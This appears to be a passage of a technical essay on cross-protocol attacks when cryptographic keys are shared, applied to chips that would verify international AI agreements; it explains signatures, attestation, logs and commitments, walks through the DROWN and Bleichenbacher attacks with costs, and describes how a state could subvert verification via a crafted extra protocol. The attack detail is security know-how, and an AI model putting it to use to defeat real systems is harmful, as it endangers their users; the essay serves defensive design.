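# Cross-protocol attacks when attestation, signing and commitment schemes share keys

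## Keys, signatures, attestation, logs and commitments in AI treaty verification

A cross-protocol attack breaks one cryptographic protocol by exploiting another that uses the same key or other secret state. Either protocol might have been safe if it had its own key. The best-known case is DROWN, a 2016 attack that decrypted modern web traffic by exploiting an obsolete protocol that used the same key. Key separation, an old engineering rule that each key should have only one purpose, is meant to prevent such attacks. Engineers break this rule fairly often, for reasons such as cost, storage space and the trouble of certifying a second key.

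Key sharing could also matter in hardware that states would use to check each other's compliance with an agreement about AI. No such agreement is in force, and nobody has yet deployed such hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four include verification mechanisms inside the AI chip and three include offline licensing, under which a chip needs a renewed permit to keep working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "prover" for the state, with its companies, whose AI computing is under scrutiny, and "verifier" for the other state or an inspectorate that checks the prover's claims. The verifier's basic difficulty is that it is far from the chip, which is in its rival's building, and its reasons for believing the chip's messages are largely cryptographic.

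### Signatures and what it means to forge one

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) defines a digital signature scheme as three algorithms, and cryptographers still use essentially the same definition. Key generation takes a security parameter $k$, which sets the length of the keys, and outputs a matching public key $P$ and secret (or private) key $S$. Signing takes a message $M$ and $S$ and outputs a signature. Verification takes the message, the signature and $P$, and returns true or false. Anyone can use $P$ to check signatures, but only the holder of $S$ should be able to make them.

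Most systems apply a hash function $H$ to a document before signing. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest, typically 32 bytes. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest or recover an unpredictable input from its digest. Signing the digest is as good as signing the whole document and takes much less computation. However, the component holding the secret key often receives only 32 random-looking bytes, which is not enough to determine what it is signing.

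"Secure" has a precise meaning here, and cryptographers state it as a game:

1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker $P$.
2. The attacker submits a message $M_1$ of its choice and receives a valid signature on it. It then chooses $M_2$ in the light of that answer, and so on up to $M_q$.
3. The attacker outputs a message $M^*$ and a signature $s^*$. It wins if $s^*$ verifies under $P$ and $M^*$ is not one of $M_1, \dots, M_q$.

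A scheme is unforgeable if every polynomial-time attacker wins with negligible probability, meaning a probability that falls below $1/p(k)$ for every polynomial $p$ as $k$ grows. This definition is demanding because a single forged signature counts as a break, even if the message $M^*$ is meaningless.

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the messages because some signers, such as a notary public, sign more or less whatever people bring in. They also knew that this kind of attack breaks a scheme by Michael Rabin, in which the public key is a number $n$, the product of two large primes, and a signature on $M$ is a square root of $M$ modulo $n$. An attacker who only observes signatures faces a problem as hard as factoring $n$. An attacker who can choose a message picks a random $x$ and asks for a signature on $x^2 \bmod n$. The signer returns a root $y$ without knowing which root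 the attacker started from, so about half the time $y$ is neither $x$ nor $-x$. The greatest common divisor of $x+y$ and $n$ is then one of the two primes, which gives the attacker the entire secret key even though the signer followed the scheme correctly.

Cryptographers call a signer in this position an oracle, meaning a party or device that performs a secret-key operation on inputs the attacker chooses. The game above has only one oracle, which signs messages under one scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues were careful to claim only that they believed their attack was the most powerful one open to an enemy "restricted to using the signature scheme in a natural manner". If the same $S$ also decrypts messages for another protocol, the attacker gets answers that the game never provided for, and the security proof doesn't cover the case. The combination may still be safe, but that requires a separate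 proof.

There is a second gap, which I suspect is easier to overlook because the signature scheme works perfectly in it.

The security game for signatures treats a message as a string of bits, and Goldwasser and colleagues state explicitly that a signature produced by the real signer is not a forgery, whatever anyone later claims about it. If two programs accept signatures under the same key, and one program reads a string as a diary entry while the other reads the same string as an order, then a signer who honestly signs the diary entry has also signed the order. The second program then accepts an order that the signer never meant to give, even though no one has forged a signature under the game's definition.

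### Quotes, log heads and commitments

Attestation is a device's signed report of what hardware and software it is running. *Who Governs the Machine?*, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) in full citation,

 a taxonomy of machine identities, describes the core of it: a key anchored in the hardware signs a measurement of the running software, so that a distant party can check both what is running and where. The measurement is a chain of hashes. As each piece of software $c_i$ loads, the device computes $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$, where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, and the last value depends on every piece and on their order. The verifier compares it with a reference value for approved software. The signed message that carries all this is a quote. It also contains a challenge, a fresh random value from the verifier, because otherwise the prover could record a good quote on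 Monday, swap the software and replay the recording on Tuesday. In a treaty, a quote could show an inspectorate that a chip is running the agreed monitoring firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a further use, in which a developer demonstrates properties of a workload to a regulator without revealing the model's architecture, training data or weights.

A quote covers only one moment, so to check a device's history the verifier needs a log that the device can add to but from which nobody can remove entries undetected. The device again chains hashes, $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$ for entries $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and signs the latest value. This signed value, called the log head, fixes the whole content of the log at that moment, because altering entry 5 later would change $h_5$ and every hash after it. The treaty use goes back at least to Shavit's *What does it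 take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes that a chip occasionally take snapshots of the model weights in its memory and hash them. The chip either stores the hash or signs it with its private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, in which case it must wait for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work. Shavit's chip signs hashes individually rather than signing one log head for a whole series.

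A commitment lets its owner fix a secret now and reveal it later. The simplest kind is $c = H(m \,\|\, r)$, where $m$ is the secret and $r$ is a long random value. The owner publishes $c$ and later opens the commitment by publishing $m$ and $r$. A commitment must be hiding, so that $c$ reveals nothing useful about $m$, and binding, so that the owner cannot open $c$ to some other $m'$. Hiding requires $r$ because without it, anyone could hash a list of plausible secrets and look for a match.

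Some commitment schemes have a trapdoor, secret knowledge that lets its holder open a commitment to a different value. Pedersen's scheme, for example, works in a group of prime order $q$ with two public elements $g$ and $h$, and a commitment to $m$ is $C = g^m h^r$. Whoever knows the number $t$ with $h = g^t$ can pick any $m'$, set $r' = r + (m - m')/t \bmod q$, and open the same $C$ to $m'$, so the scheme is binding only on a party that doesn't know $t$.

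Researchers proposed using commitments in arms control treaties before AI treaties. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes an escrow for states that refuse to declare military sites early in a negotiation because they fear giving away useful information too soon. The escrow lets such a state make a complete declaration at the outset and commit to its content. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) chains commitments into a "passport" for each warhead to prevent anyone from rewriting its history. An AI developer could commit to a model's weights in much the same way.

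### The state as adversary

The prover owns the machine, so it decides when the chip boots, which workloads and data go in, and which of the chip's messages reach the verifier and when. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat a state under verification as a covert adversary, one that will cheat if it expects to escape detection. They think such a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the effort, and they note that it may have helped design or manufacture the device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also assume attackers with a state's resources.

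Protection against all this depends on the assumption that the prover cannot read the device key, the private key inside a chip or monitoring device that it operates. Baker and colleagues use a slightly weaker and more realistic version, that the prover cannot read or overwrite the key without leaving evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe one way to achieve this, which is to derive the key from physical properties of the enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a conductive mesh in its wall. Cutting the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer reconstruct its key or sign anything.

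This overestimates the security of present-day hardware. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed two practical attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a processor on which much attestation relies. Both attacks require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the recovery of a root attestation secret from an AMD server chip using software alone. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attack better, but this helps little when the guards work for the party suspected of cheating.

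Still, the assumption that the enclosure holds is the right one for studying shared keys. A prover that has extracted the device key can sign anything, and separating keys inside the chip will not restore trust in the stolen one. Cross-protocol attacks matter when the prover has only the device's normal interfaces to work with, and they would leave no broken seal for an inspector to find.

### What the proposals ask of the chip

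Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from chips to whistleblowers. The first relies on features inside the AI chip, of which only secure boot is indispensable. Secure boot ensures that the chip runs only approved system software (its firmware and operating system). It must be at least tamper-evident, and to this end it should include a secure private key with which the system software can sign messages. Today the chip's vendor usually approves the system software. If the verifier distrusts the vendor, Baker and colleagues suggest that the vendor's key might be revoked and the authority to approve software given to the verifier. The verifier would then need an inspector key, a private key of its own with authority over chips in the other country.

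They build signed workload certificates on this base. The prover loads a job with a declaration of whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the running data, or records what the verifier needs to check it later. The chip then signs a certificate stating, for example, that certain code and data produced a certain model. A prover might delete a certificate it wants to hide, so the chip could also keep a count of certificates in secure storage and sign the count together with a fresh challenge. Another option is to attach the computing time to each certificate and check whether the total accounts for all the chips.

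Other designs move the checking out of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate "guarantee processor" that watches the accelerator, signs a certificate when a rule has been met, and accepts updates only if the required parties approve. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss joint design and oversight of production, so that rival states could trust the same device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the checks even farther from the chip, in a gateway device that taps a cluster's network traffic. Moving the checks can make the trusted part smaller and easier to inspect, but a device that signs its reports still has a key, and someone still has to decide what else that key is used for.

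None of this is ready for a treaty. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers certificates that tie a single output to its input, the model weights and the hardware configuration. Anyone holding the model's public commitment could check such a certificate. The paper finds no vendor that sells them and rates the idea "Requires R&D". Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust, and note that hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. They calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The layout of keys should therefore be debated before the chips are made.

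### A constructed example: one chip and one inspector key

The following design is invented and does not describe any product, any treaty or any of the proposals above. It provides the kinds of functions those proposals call for, using as few secrets as possible.

The chip holds a root secret $R$ from manufacture and derives a device key from it. The inspectorate keeps the matching public key on file. The device key signs both quotes and log heads. The chip also makes commitments to model weights. It computes the random value $r$ for each commitment from $R$ and a counter, so it doesn't have to store $r$ until the opening. The inspectorate has a single inspector key, and every chip contains the matching public key.

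| Message | Maker | Secret behind it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | Chip | Device key | Software measurements, the challenge, other fields |
| Log head | Chip | Device key | Hash that fixes the log so far |
| Commitment | Chip | Root secret | Concealed digest of model weights |
| Challenge | Inspectorate | Inspector key | Fresh random value |
| Software approval | Inspectorate | Inspector key | Digest of a permitted firmware image |
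| Licence | Inspectorate | Inspector key | Chip's identity and an expiry date |

In normal operation, the chip boots only firmware that carries an approval. The inspectorate sends a signed challenge, and the chip checks the signature before it answers with a quote. During a training run, the chip logs its snapshots, commits to the weights and sends out a log head every hour. If everything matches the prover's declarations, the inspectorate issues a licence for the next month.

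A designer could defend each of these choices. With a single device key per chip, the inspectorate has only one public key to certify and track for each of perhaps millions of chips, and with a single root secret, the enclosure has only one secret to protect. We also assume that each part is secure on its own: the signature scheme is unforgeable in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody can find collisions in the hash function, the prover cannot read $R$ or the device key, and the inspectorate keeps its own key safe.

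## How DROWN decrypted modern traffic through an obsolete protocol

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, grew out of an older family called SSL, whose second version, SSLv2, dates from 1995. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel et al., 2016) showed that an attacker could record TLS connections between an up-to-date browser and server, and later decrypt one of them using any machine that still accepted SSLv2 under the same RSA key. The browser never used SSLv2, and the other machine could be a mail server whose only connection to the website was the shared key.

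### RSA in small numbers

An RSA public key consists of a number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent $e$. The private key is an exponent $d$ that undoes $e$. For example, suppose $N = 55$, $e = 3$ and $d = 27$. To encrypt 2, the sender computes $2^3 = 8$. The holder of the private key computes $8^{27} \bmod 55$ and gets 2 back. Real keys work the same way, with an $N$ of about 2,048 bits.

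Suppose an attacker has seen the ciphertext 8 and wants to find the plaintext. The attacker can multiply 8 by $3^3 = 27$, which gives 216, or 51 modulo 55. The number 51 decrypts to 6, three times the original plaintext. This works for any multiplier $s$, because $m^e \cdot s^e = (ms)^e$. Cryptographers call this property malleability. If the key holder refuses to decrypt 8 but will decrypt 51, the attacker can divide the answer by 3 to recover the original plaintext.

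RSA signing uses the same arithmetic as decryption. To sign the number 8, the key holder computes $8^{27} \bmod 55 = 2$, and anyone can check the signature by confirming that $2^3 = 8$. Real systems format a message differently before signing than before encrypting, but the private-key step is identical, so anyone who can get a machine to decrypt arbitrary numbers can also get signatures from it.

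### Padding, and an attack that needs one bit at a time

Software doesn't encrypt bare numbers like 2. In the format that SSL and TLS used, PKCS#1 v1.5, the sender first builds a block as long as $N$:

$$00 \,\|\, 02 \,\|\, \text{padding} \,\|\, 00 \,\|\, \text{data}$$

The padding is at least eight random nonzero bytes. After decrypting, the receiver checks that the result starts with 00 02, looks for the next zero byte and takes everything after it as the data.

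Bleichenbacher (1998) showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* that this check can reveal the whole message. His attacker sends ciphertexts and learns only whether each one decrypts to a correctly formatted block. A server that returned an error message for bad padding gave the attacker this information.

The attack relies on the fact that a block starting with 00 02 is a number in a known range. If $N$ is $k$ bytes long and $B = 2^{8(k-2)}$, the block lies between $2B$ and $3B$. The attacker has a ciphertext for an unknown $m$ and uses malleability to make ciphertexts for $ms$, with many different values of $s$. The server rejects most of them. When it accepts one, the attacker knows that for some whole number $r$

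$$\frac{2B + rN}{s} \le m < \frac{3B + rN}{s}.$$

Only a few values of $r$ fit what the attacker already knows. Once a single interval remains, the attacker can choose each $s$ so that an acceptance roughly halves the interval, until only one number is left.

Suppose a server using the small key, with $N = 55$, accepts only plaintexts from 10 to 14, and the attacker has captured the ciphertext 23 of a valid message $m$. The attacker tries multipliers from 2 upward, and the server rejects each one until 10. Since $m$ is between 10 and 14, $10m$ is between 100 and 140, and 110 is the only multiple of 55 that can be subtracted from it to leave a number from 10 to 14. So $10m$ is between 120 and 124, and $m$ must be 12.

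Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would need about a million ($2^{20}$) chosen ciphertexts for a 1,024-bit key. His experiments with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million, against his own test oracle. He also pointed out that the method can produce signatures. To do this, the attacker starts from a number that isn't a properly padded ciphertext, and first has to find a multiplier that turns it into one.

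TLS kept the padding format and added a countermeasure. In its RSA key exchange, the client generates a 48-byte secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it over. Both sides derive their session keys from this secret. If the server finds bad padding, it silently substitutes a random secret and continues the handshake. The client must then send a message that proves it knows the session keys. An attacker probing with altered ciphertexts can't do this, so the connection fails in the same way whether the padding was good or bad.

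### How SSLv2 revealed the answer

SSLv2 servers used the same countermeasure, but the protocol's message order defeated it. As soon as an SSLv2 server decrypts the client's key, it encrypts a random value that the client sent earlier under the new session key. It sends the result back before the client has proved that it knows the key. An attacker therefore gets known text encrypted under whatever key the server extracted from the ciphertext. Aviram and colleagues found this behaviour in every implementation they examined.

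This sample is useful only because SSLv2 also offered "export" ciphers, which its designers had weakened to satisfy the export regulations of the time. In these ciphers the client encrypts only 5 bytes of the 16-byte key and sends the other 11 unencrypted. Five bytes have $2^{40}$ possible values, about a trillion. The team's software tested 515 million of them per second on one graphics card, so a complete search took about 36 minutes.

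To test whether some ciphertext $c$ has valid padding, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Connect to the SSLv2 server, send $c$ with 11 open key bytes, and record the reply. Search all $2^{40}$ possibilities for the five secret bytes that explain it.
2. Connect again, send the same $c$, and check whether the same five bytes also explain the new reply.

If the padding is valid, the server extracts the same five bytes both times and the check succeeds. Otherwise, it generates new random bytes for each connection and the check fails. The random substitution was meant to conceal bad padding, but it reveals it instead. A server without this countermeasure would have been open to Bleichenbacher's original attack, so careful implementation could not make SSLv2 safe.

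A successful query also reveals more than the one bit Bleichenbacher's attack used. The attacker learns eight bytes of the decrypted block: the opening 00 02, the last five bytes and the zero byte before those five.

### Converting a TLS ciphertext

The attacker can't use a recorded TLS ciphertext with this oracle unchanged. The encrypted block contains 48 bytes of data, but the SSLv2 server accepts only blocks with five, so the zero byte before the data is in the wrong place. The attacker can't decrypt the block to move that byte and can only alter the block by multiplication. A randomly chosen multiplier produces an acceptable block about once in $2^{25}$ attempts, or 34 million. At $2^{40}$ key trials per attempt, that would take an enormous amount of computation.

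Aviram and colleagues used fractions instead, a technique they took from earlier work by Bardou and others. Modulo 55, dividing by 8 means multiplying by 7, because $8 \times 7 = 56$ leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying by 7/8 therefore means multiplying by $7 \times 7 = 49$. For 16, this gives 784, which reduces to 14 modulo 55, exactly seven eighths of 16. For 17, which isn't divisible by 8, it gives 8 modulo 55, which is far from seven eighths of 17. So when the unknown block is divisible by 8, multiplying it by 7/8 makes it only slightly smaller. The result has a good chance of still beginning with 00 02, while the later bytes change completely and may include a zero where SSLv2 requires one.

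For a 2,048-bit key and the fraction 7/8, the probability of success is the product of four factors:

$$\frac{1}{8} \times 0.71 \times 0.37 \times \frac{1}{256} \approx \frac{1}{7{,}774}.$$

The factors are the chances that the block is divisible by 8, that the result still starts with 00 02, that no zero byte appears too early, and that the sixth byte from the end is zero. Their product is over four thousand times the chance of success with a random multiplier. The attacker must still record many connections, because most ciphertexts never convert and the attacker can't choose which one will.

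Once a ciphertext has converted, its plaintext has the form $m_1 = a + 2^{48}P$, where the attacker knows $a$ and the padding $P$ is unknown. Dividing by $2^{48}$ modulo $N$ gives $a \cdot 2^{-48} + P$. The attacker can compute the first term, and $P$ is eight bytes shorter than $N$, so apart from a possible carry it affects only the lower bytes. The known bytes have in effect moved from the end of the block to the front. The attacker can now work out in advance which multipliers will produce a leading 00 02 and query the server only about those. An acceptable one turns up after about 678 queries. (The actual attack shifts by 40 bits, which leaves one known byte at the end and shortens each key search to $2^{32}$ trials.)

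After two such shifts and one more successful multiplication, the attacker can apply Bleichenbacher's halving procedure, which takes about 11,000 queries. These queries need no key search, because the attacker can predict the five key bytes and only has to check the prediction. The attacker then undoes all the multipliers to recover the original TLS secret, which is enough to read that one session but doesn't reveal the server's private key.

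### What the attack cost

The best-known figures are 1,000 observed handshakes (the opening exchanges of TLS connections), 40,000 SSLv2 connections and $2^{50}$ steps of offline computation, all for a 2,048-bit key. They are round numbers from a trade-off. An attacker who tries more fractions on each ciphertext needs fewer recordings but usually has more computing to do:

| Recorded handshakes | Fractions tried on each | SSLv2 connections | Offline key trials |
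|---|---|---|---|
| 12,743 | 1 | 50,421 | $2^{49.64}$ |
| 4,036 | 2 | 41,081 | $2^{49.98}$ |
| 1,055 | 10 | 46,042 | $2^{50.63}$ |
| 906 | 8 | 39,437 | $2^{52.25}$ |

The team tested $2^{49.6}$ keys in under 8 hours on 200 rented Amazon machines, for $440. This corresponds to the first row, with its nearly 13,000 recordings. With about 1,000 recordings, the attacker would need to test twice as many keys, which would cost close to $900 at the same prices. An ordinary criminal could afford either amount.

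An attacker can collect the handshakes mostly by waiting. In the first version of their report, Aviram and colleagues noted that the Thunderbird mail program checks for new messages every ten minutes by default, so a user who leaves it running makes 1,000 connections in a week. To collect handshakes faster, an attacker could plant a script on another website that makes the victim's browser connect repeatedly. One decrypted session may be enough if it contains a password or a login cookie.

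### Who was exposed

The team scanned the internet in January and February 2016. Of about 35 million web servers offering encrypted connections (HTTPS), 17% accepted SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable because many of the others shared a key with a machine that accepted it. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, 10% accepted SSLv2 and 22% were vulnerable. Mail servers were a large part of the problem. On the standard port for mail transfer, 28% of servers accepted SSLv2, because operators reasoned that bad encryption was better than none, and mail is sent unencrypted when the two sides can't agree on a protocol.

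Some servers still accepted SSLv2 even though their operators believed they had turned it off. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, removed the SSLv2 ciphers from its default list in 2010 but left the protocol code running. Because of a bug, a client could select one of these ciphers even though the server hadn't offered it.

Another OpenSSL bug made a much faster attack possible. Affected versions let a client send unencrypted key bytes even for full-strength ciphers, and used them in place of the encrypted ones. An attacker could therefore choose the entire key in advance by sending as many unencrypted bytes as the key was long. If the server's reply matched this key, the padding was valid. If not, the server had substituted random bytes. Each test took one connection and a single trial decryption. The attack ran in under a minute on one processor core, fast enough to break into a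 connection while the browser was still waiting for it to open. The attacker could then impersonate the server and insist on RSA key exchange even if the real server preferred something else. The bug had been in the code since at least 1998. A patch for an unrelated problem removed it in March 2015 without anyone noticing, but a year later 26% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable through it.

### Forging a signature with a decryption oracle

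QUIC, which Google designed to open secure connections faster, relied on the server config, a list of connection settings that the server signed with its RSA key. Because RSA signing and decryption are the same operation, an attacker could write a false config with a distant expiry date, format it for signing and treat the resulting number as a ciphertext. Decrypting that number through the SSLv2 oracle would produce a valid signature, which the attacker could use to impersonate the server indefinitely. The server didn't have to support QUIC, because the attacker could announce support for it over an unencrypted connection.

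Forging a signature this way is harder than decrypting TLS traffic. The starting number isn't a padded ciphertext, so the fractions don't help and the attacker has to rely on random multipliers. Aviram and colleagues calculated that the attack would take about $2^{25}$ queries and $2^{65}$ key trials, which would cost $9.5 million at Amazon's prices. Against servers with the OpenSSL bugs, it would need either $2^{25}$ connections with very little computing or $2^{17}$ connections with $2^{58}$ trials. The team ran the TLS attack but only estimated these figures. A later case suggests that the principle holds in practice. According to the security firm Paragon Initiative Enterprises, Hanno Böck and others used a variant of Bleichenbacher's attack in 2017 to sign a message of their choice with Facebook's RSA key.

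### Was the shared key to blame?

One could argue that the problem was SSLv2 itself, not key sharing. In line with this view, Metzger (2016), in *DROWN attack on SSLv2 enabled servers*, advised administrators on the day of the announcement to upgrade immediately or at least turn SSLv2 off for good, and did not mention keys. The advice was right, since turning off SSLv2 on every machine with a given key stops the attack without replacing the key.

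People had known for two decades that SSLv2 was broken, but they tolerated it because they thought its flaws could harm only those who used it. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reported that security professionals hadn't seen SSLv2 support as a threat, because modern browsers would never use it. That reasoning would have been correct if SSLv2 had had its own key, because an attacker querying the old server would have learned nothing about TLS traffic encrypted under a different key. The scan results also suggest that key sharing was the problem, since more than half of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates didn't accept SSLv2 themselves and were connected to it only through a shared key.

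The attack on recorded traffic therefore needed both the broken protocol and the shared key, and removing either would have prevented it. Only TLS connections that used RSA key exchange were at risk, because only they sent the session secret in a form that the server's long-term key could decrypt. For a designer, the shared key is the more important fault. Disabling a broken protocol helps only after someone has recognised the danger, which in this case took until 2016, while separate keys would have limited the damage without anyone having to predict which protocol would fail. In a treaty device, old firmware that can still use the device key would pose much the same risk as SSLv2 did.

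Separate keys would not have been enough against the faster attack, however. Suppose a company gives its website one key and its old mail server another, but the mail server's certificate also lists the website's name. An attacker in the middle can present the mail server's certificate to the browser, which will accept it for the website, and then use SSLv2 to break the key exchange. When only shared keys were counted, 14% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates were open to impersonation. Including cases like this one raised the figure to 22%. Aviram and colleagues concluded that "keys should be single use", but also noted that there was no widely supported way to tie a certificate to a particular protocol, so the browser could not tell that a key was meant only for mail.

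### What changed afterwards

OpenSSL responded by making it impossible to configure a TLS server that is vulnerable to DROWN. Microsoft had already disabled SSLv2 in all supported versions of its web server. Google restricted QUIC to an approved list of servers and planned to include a random value from the client in the signed config, so that an attacker could no longer reuse a forged config indefinitely.

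RSA key exchange itself lasted longer. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, doesn't include it, but TLS 1.2 continued to allow it. In July 2026 the internet's main standards body published a standard by DROWN's lead author, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026), which prohibits clients from offering RSA key exchange and servers from selecting it. The earlier rule had only advised against it. Aviram gives three reasons for the change. RSA key exchange lacks forward secrecy, so anyone who obtains the server's private key can decrypt all previously recorded traffic. New variants of Bleichenbacher's attack appear every few years because the countermeasure is difficult to implement correctly. And TLS 1.2 has no convenient way to restrict a key to one use, so a single vulnerable machine endangers every other machine with the same RSA key.

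The last problem can affect even servers that fully comply with the new standard. A year before DROWN, Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky showed that a Bleichenbacher attack could threaten the draft of TLS 1.3, which had dropped RSA key exchange, if a server used the same certificate for older versions. TLS 1.3 servers can still sign with RSA keys. If any machine decrypts with the same key and reveals whether the padding was valid, an attacker may be able to use it to forge those signatures.

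## What makes an attack cross-protocol

DROWN needed two protocols and one key. To generalise from it, let $P$ and $Q$ be protocols whose participants use the same secret $S$, which may be a key or any other hidden value. An attack on $P$ is cross-protocol if an attacker with stated powers cannot break $P$ alone, but can break it by also taking part in runs of $Q$. Write $A^{P(S)}$ for an attacker $A$ that can interact with parties running $P$ under $S$. Then

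$$\Pr[A^{P(S)} \text{ breaks } P] \text{ is negligible for every permitted } A,$$
$$\Pr[A^{P(S),\,Q(S)} \text{ breaks } P] \text{ is not negligible for some permitted } A.$$

The definition requires $Q$ to share the secret because otherwise $Q$ would not help the attacker. If $Q$ ran under an unrelated secret $S'$, the attacker could generate its own secret in place of $S'$ and simulate every run of $Q$. Any attack on $P$ that used $Q$ would then also work without it, and by assumption no such attack exists. This argument fails if the parties running $P$ also accept messages made with $S'$, because they would not accept messages made with the attacker's substitute. This exception matters for ALPACA, discussed below.

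Few deployed protocols have a security proof, so "cannot break $P$ alone" usually means that nobody knows how to break it. The simulation argument still suggests a practical test: giving $Q$ its own key and checking whether the attack still works. DROWN's attack on recorded traffic stops working when the keys are separate.

### The chosen protocol attack

The DROWN attack exploits a weak $Q$ that is already running. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) points out that an attacker might instead design a new $Q$ that uses the same key material as the target. The new protocol is "individually very strong" and does damage only in combination with the target, so a reviewer who looked at it alone would have no reason to object.

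*Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) gives an example in which the other protocol looks harmless. The target is a hardened version of a classic protocol in which a trusted server supplies a session key to two parties, Alice and Bob. Every message names its sender, receiver, protocol, run and place in the sequence. In message 3, Alice forwards Bob his copy of the key. In message 4, Bob shows that he has the key by using it to encrypt both a hash of the message's header and a random number.

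The partner is a protocol for monitoring devices, which might be used to show that a guard is at his post. A server sends a device a random challenge, and the device encrypts the challenge under the session key and returns it. The device doesn't check the challenge's format, which seems reasonable for something that ought to look random. Suppose Alice is such a device and starts using the session key before the handshake has finished. The attack then takes four steps:

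1. The attacker blocks message 3, so Bob never gets the key.
2. Posing as Bob, the attacker sends Alice a "challenge" made up of the hash that belongs in message 4 and a random number. The header is public, so anyone can compute the hash.
3. Alice encrypts this under the session key and returns it.
4. The attacker sends her own answer back to her as message 4.

Alice now believes that she has completed a handshake with Bob, although Bob took no part in it. Canetti and colleagues considered the hardened protocol about as strong as a protocol can be by itself, but its labelling did not prevent this attack because the monitoring protocol would encrypt any message, including a correctly labelled one.

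Kelsey and colleagues also claimed, and Canetti and colleagues restate, that for any cryptographic protocol $P$, someone can construct another protocol $Q$ that interacts with it insecurely, provided the two share a secret $S$. The rightful holder of $S$ takes part in $P$ by performing certain computations with $S$. An attacker's $Q$ can be a sound protocol that serves some other purpose with a separate key, plus a step in which the device performs any of $P$'s computations with $S$ on request. The extra step does not harm $Q$'s own purpose, but it lets an attacker play the holder's part in $P$ by requesting each computation when it is needed. No sensible reviewer would approve this $Q$ for a device that also runs $P$. Canetti and colleagues concede that such protocols are not always realistic, but they credit Kelsey and colleagues with many examples that are.

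The claim is that for every $P$ there is some $Q$ that breaks it, which is much weaker than saying that every $Q$ breaks it. If two states agreed on a fixed list of six protocols for one key, the claim would leave open whether those six are safe together. A proof could show that they are, and it would also cover any smaller selection, since an attacker can always ignore a protocol, but it would not cover a seventh. In a hypothetical AI treaty, the prover might itself propose the seventh, perhaps as a diagnostic feature in a firmware update, which would put it in exactly the position of Kelsey and colleagues' attacker. The new feature would therefore need to be reviewed together with the six existing protocols.

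Some evidence suggests that protocols also interfere without anyone intending it. In *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, Cremers (2006) examined 30 protocols from the research literature and found new attacks on 23 of them when they ran alongside each other with shared key structures. These were formal models of published designs, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often deployed systems are vulnerable. Still, the result counts against assuming that independently designed protocols will usually be safe together. Analysts can automate part of the search for such attacks. In *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade (2017) did this with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove security properties of protocols or find counterexamples.

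### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is a message that is valid in two protocols because their formats overlap. An honest party produces it for $Q$, and the attacker delivers it unchanged to someone running $P$, who accepts it. This requires no mathematics from the attacker. The diary entry that another program reads as an order is an example.

Another mechanism is an oracle, whose answers can help the attacker even if no party to $P$ would accept them as messages. DROWN's SSLv2 server was an oracle that revealed whether a ciphertext had valid padding. Sometimes the oracle is hardly a protocol at all. In an attack that George Davida described in 1982, the attacker takes an RSA ciphertext meant for Bob, multiplies it by $x^e$ and sends him the result. Bob decrypts it to $m \cdot x$, sees gibberish and throws it away. If the attacker can get at Bob's discarded files, dividing by $x$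 gives the secret message $m$. The oracle here consists of Bob's decryption software and his waste bin. (The first two mechanisms can also occur together. Alice's monitoring device was an oracle, and its output was a valid message in the target protocol.)

Shared session state can do the same damage when a key or a record of what the parties have agreed carries over from one procedure to another. Canetti and colleagues describe a very early version of SSL in which the server could ask a client to prove its identity by signing the session key together with a challenge. The signature did not indicate whether the session was new or resumed, or whether it used strong encryption or the weak export kind. Suppose an attacker cracks the key of a weak session while it is still in use, and the client then tries to resume that session. The attacker opens a new session with the server in the client's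 name, using strong encryption but the same cracked key. When the server asks for a signature, the attacker passes the request to the client, who signs, believing the request belongs to the resumption. The attacker returns the signature and gets whatever privileges the server reserves for clients with strong encryption. The mode-switch attack on SPDM, a standard for device attestation, also exploits state shared between two ways of opening a session.

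Finally, two schemes can share randomness even if they have different keys. If a device makes a Schnorr-type signature with a secret one-time number and later publishes that number to open a commitment, anyone can calculate the device's signing key.

### Replay, relay, downgrade and theft

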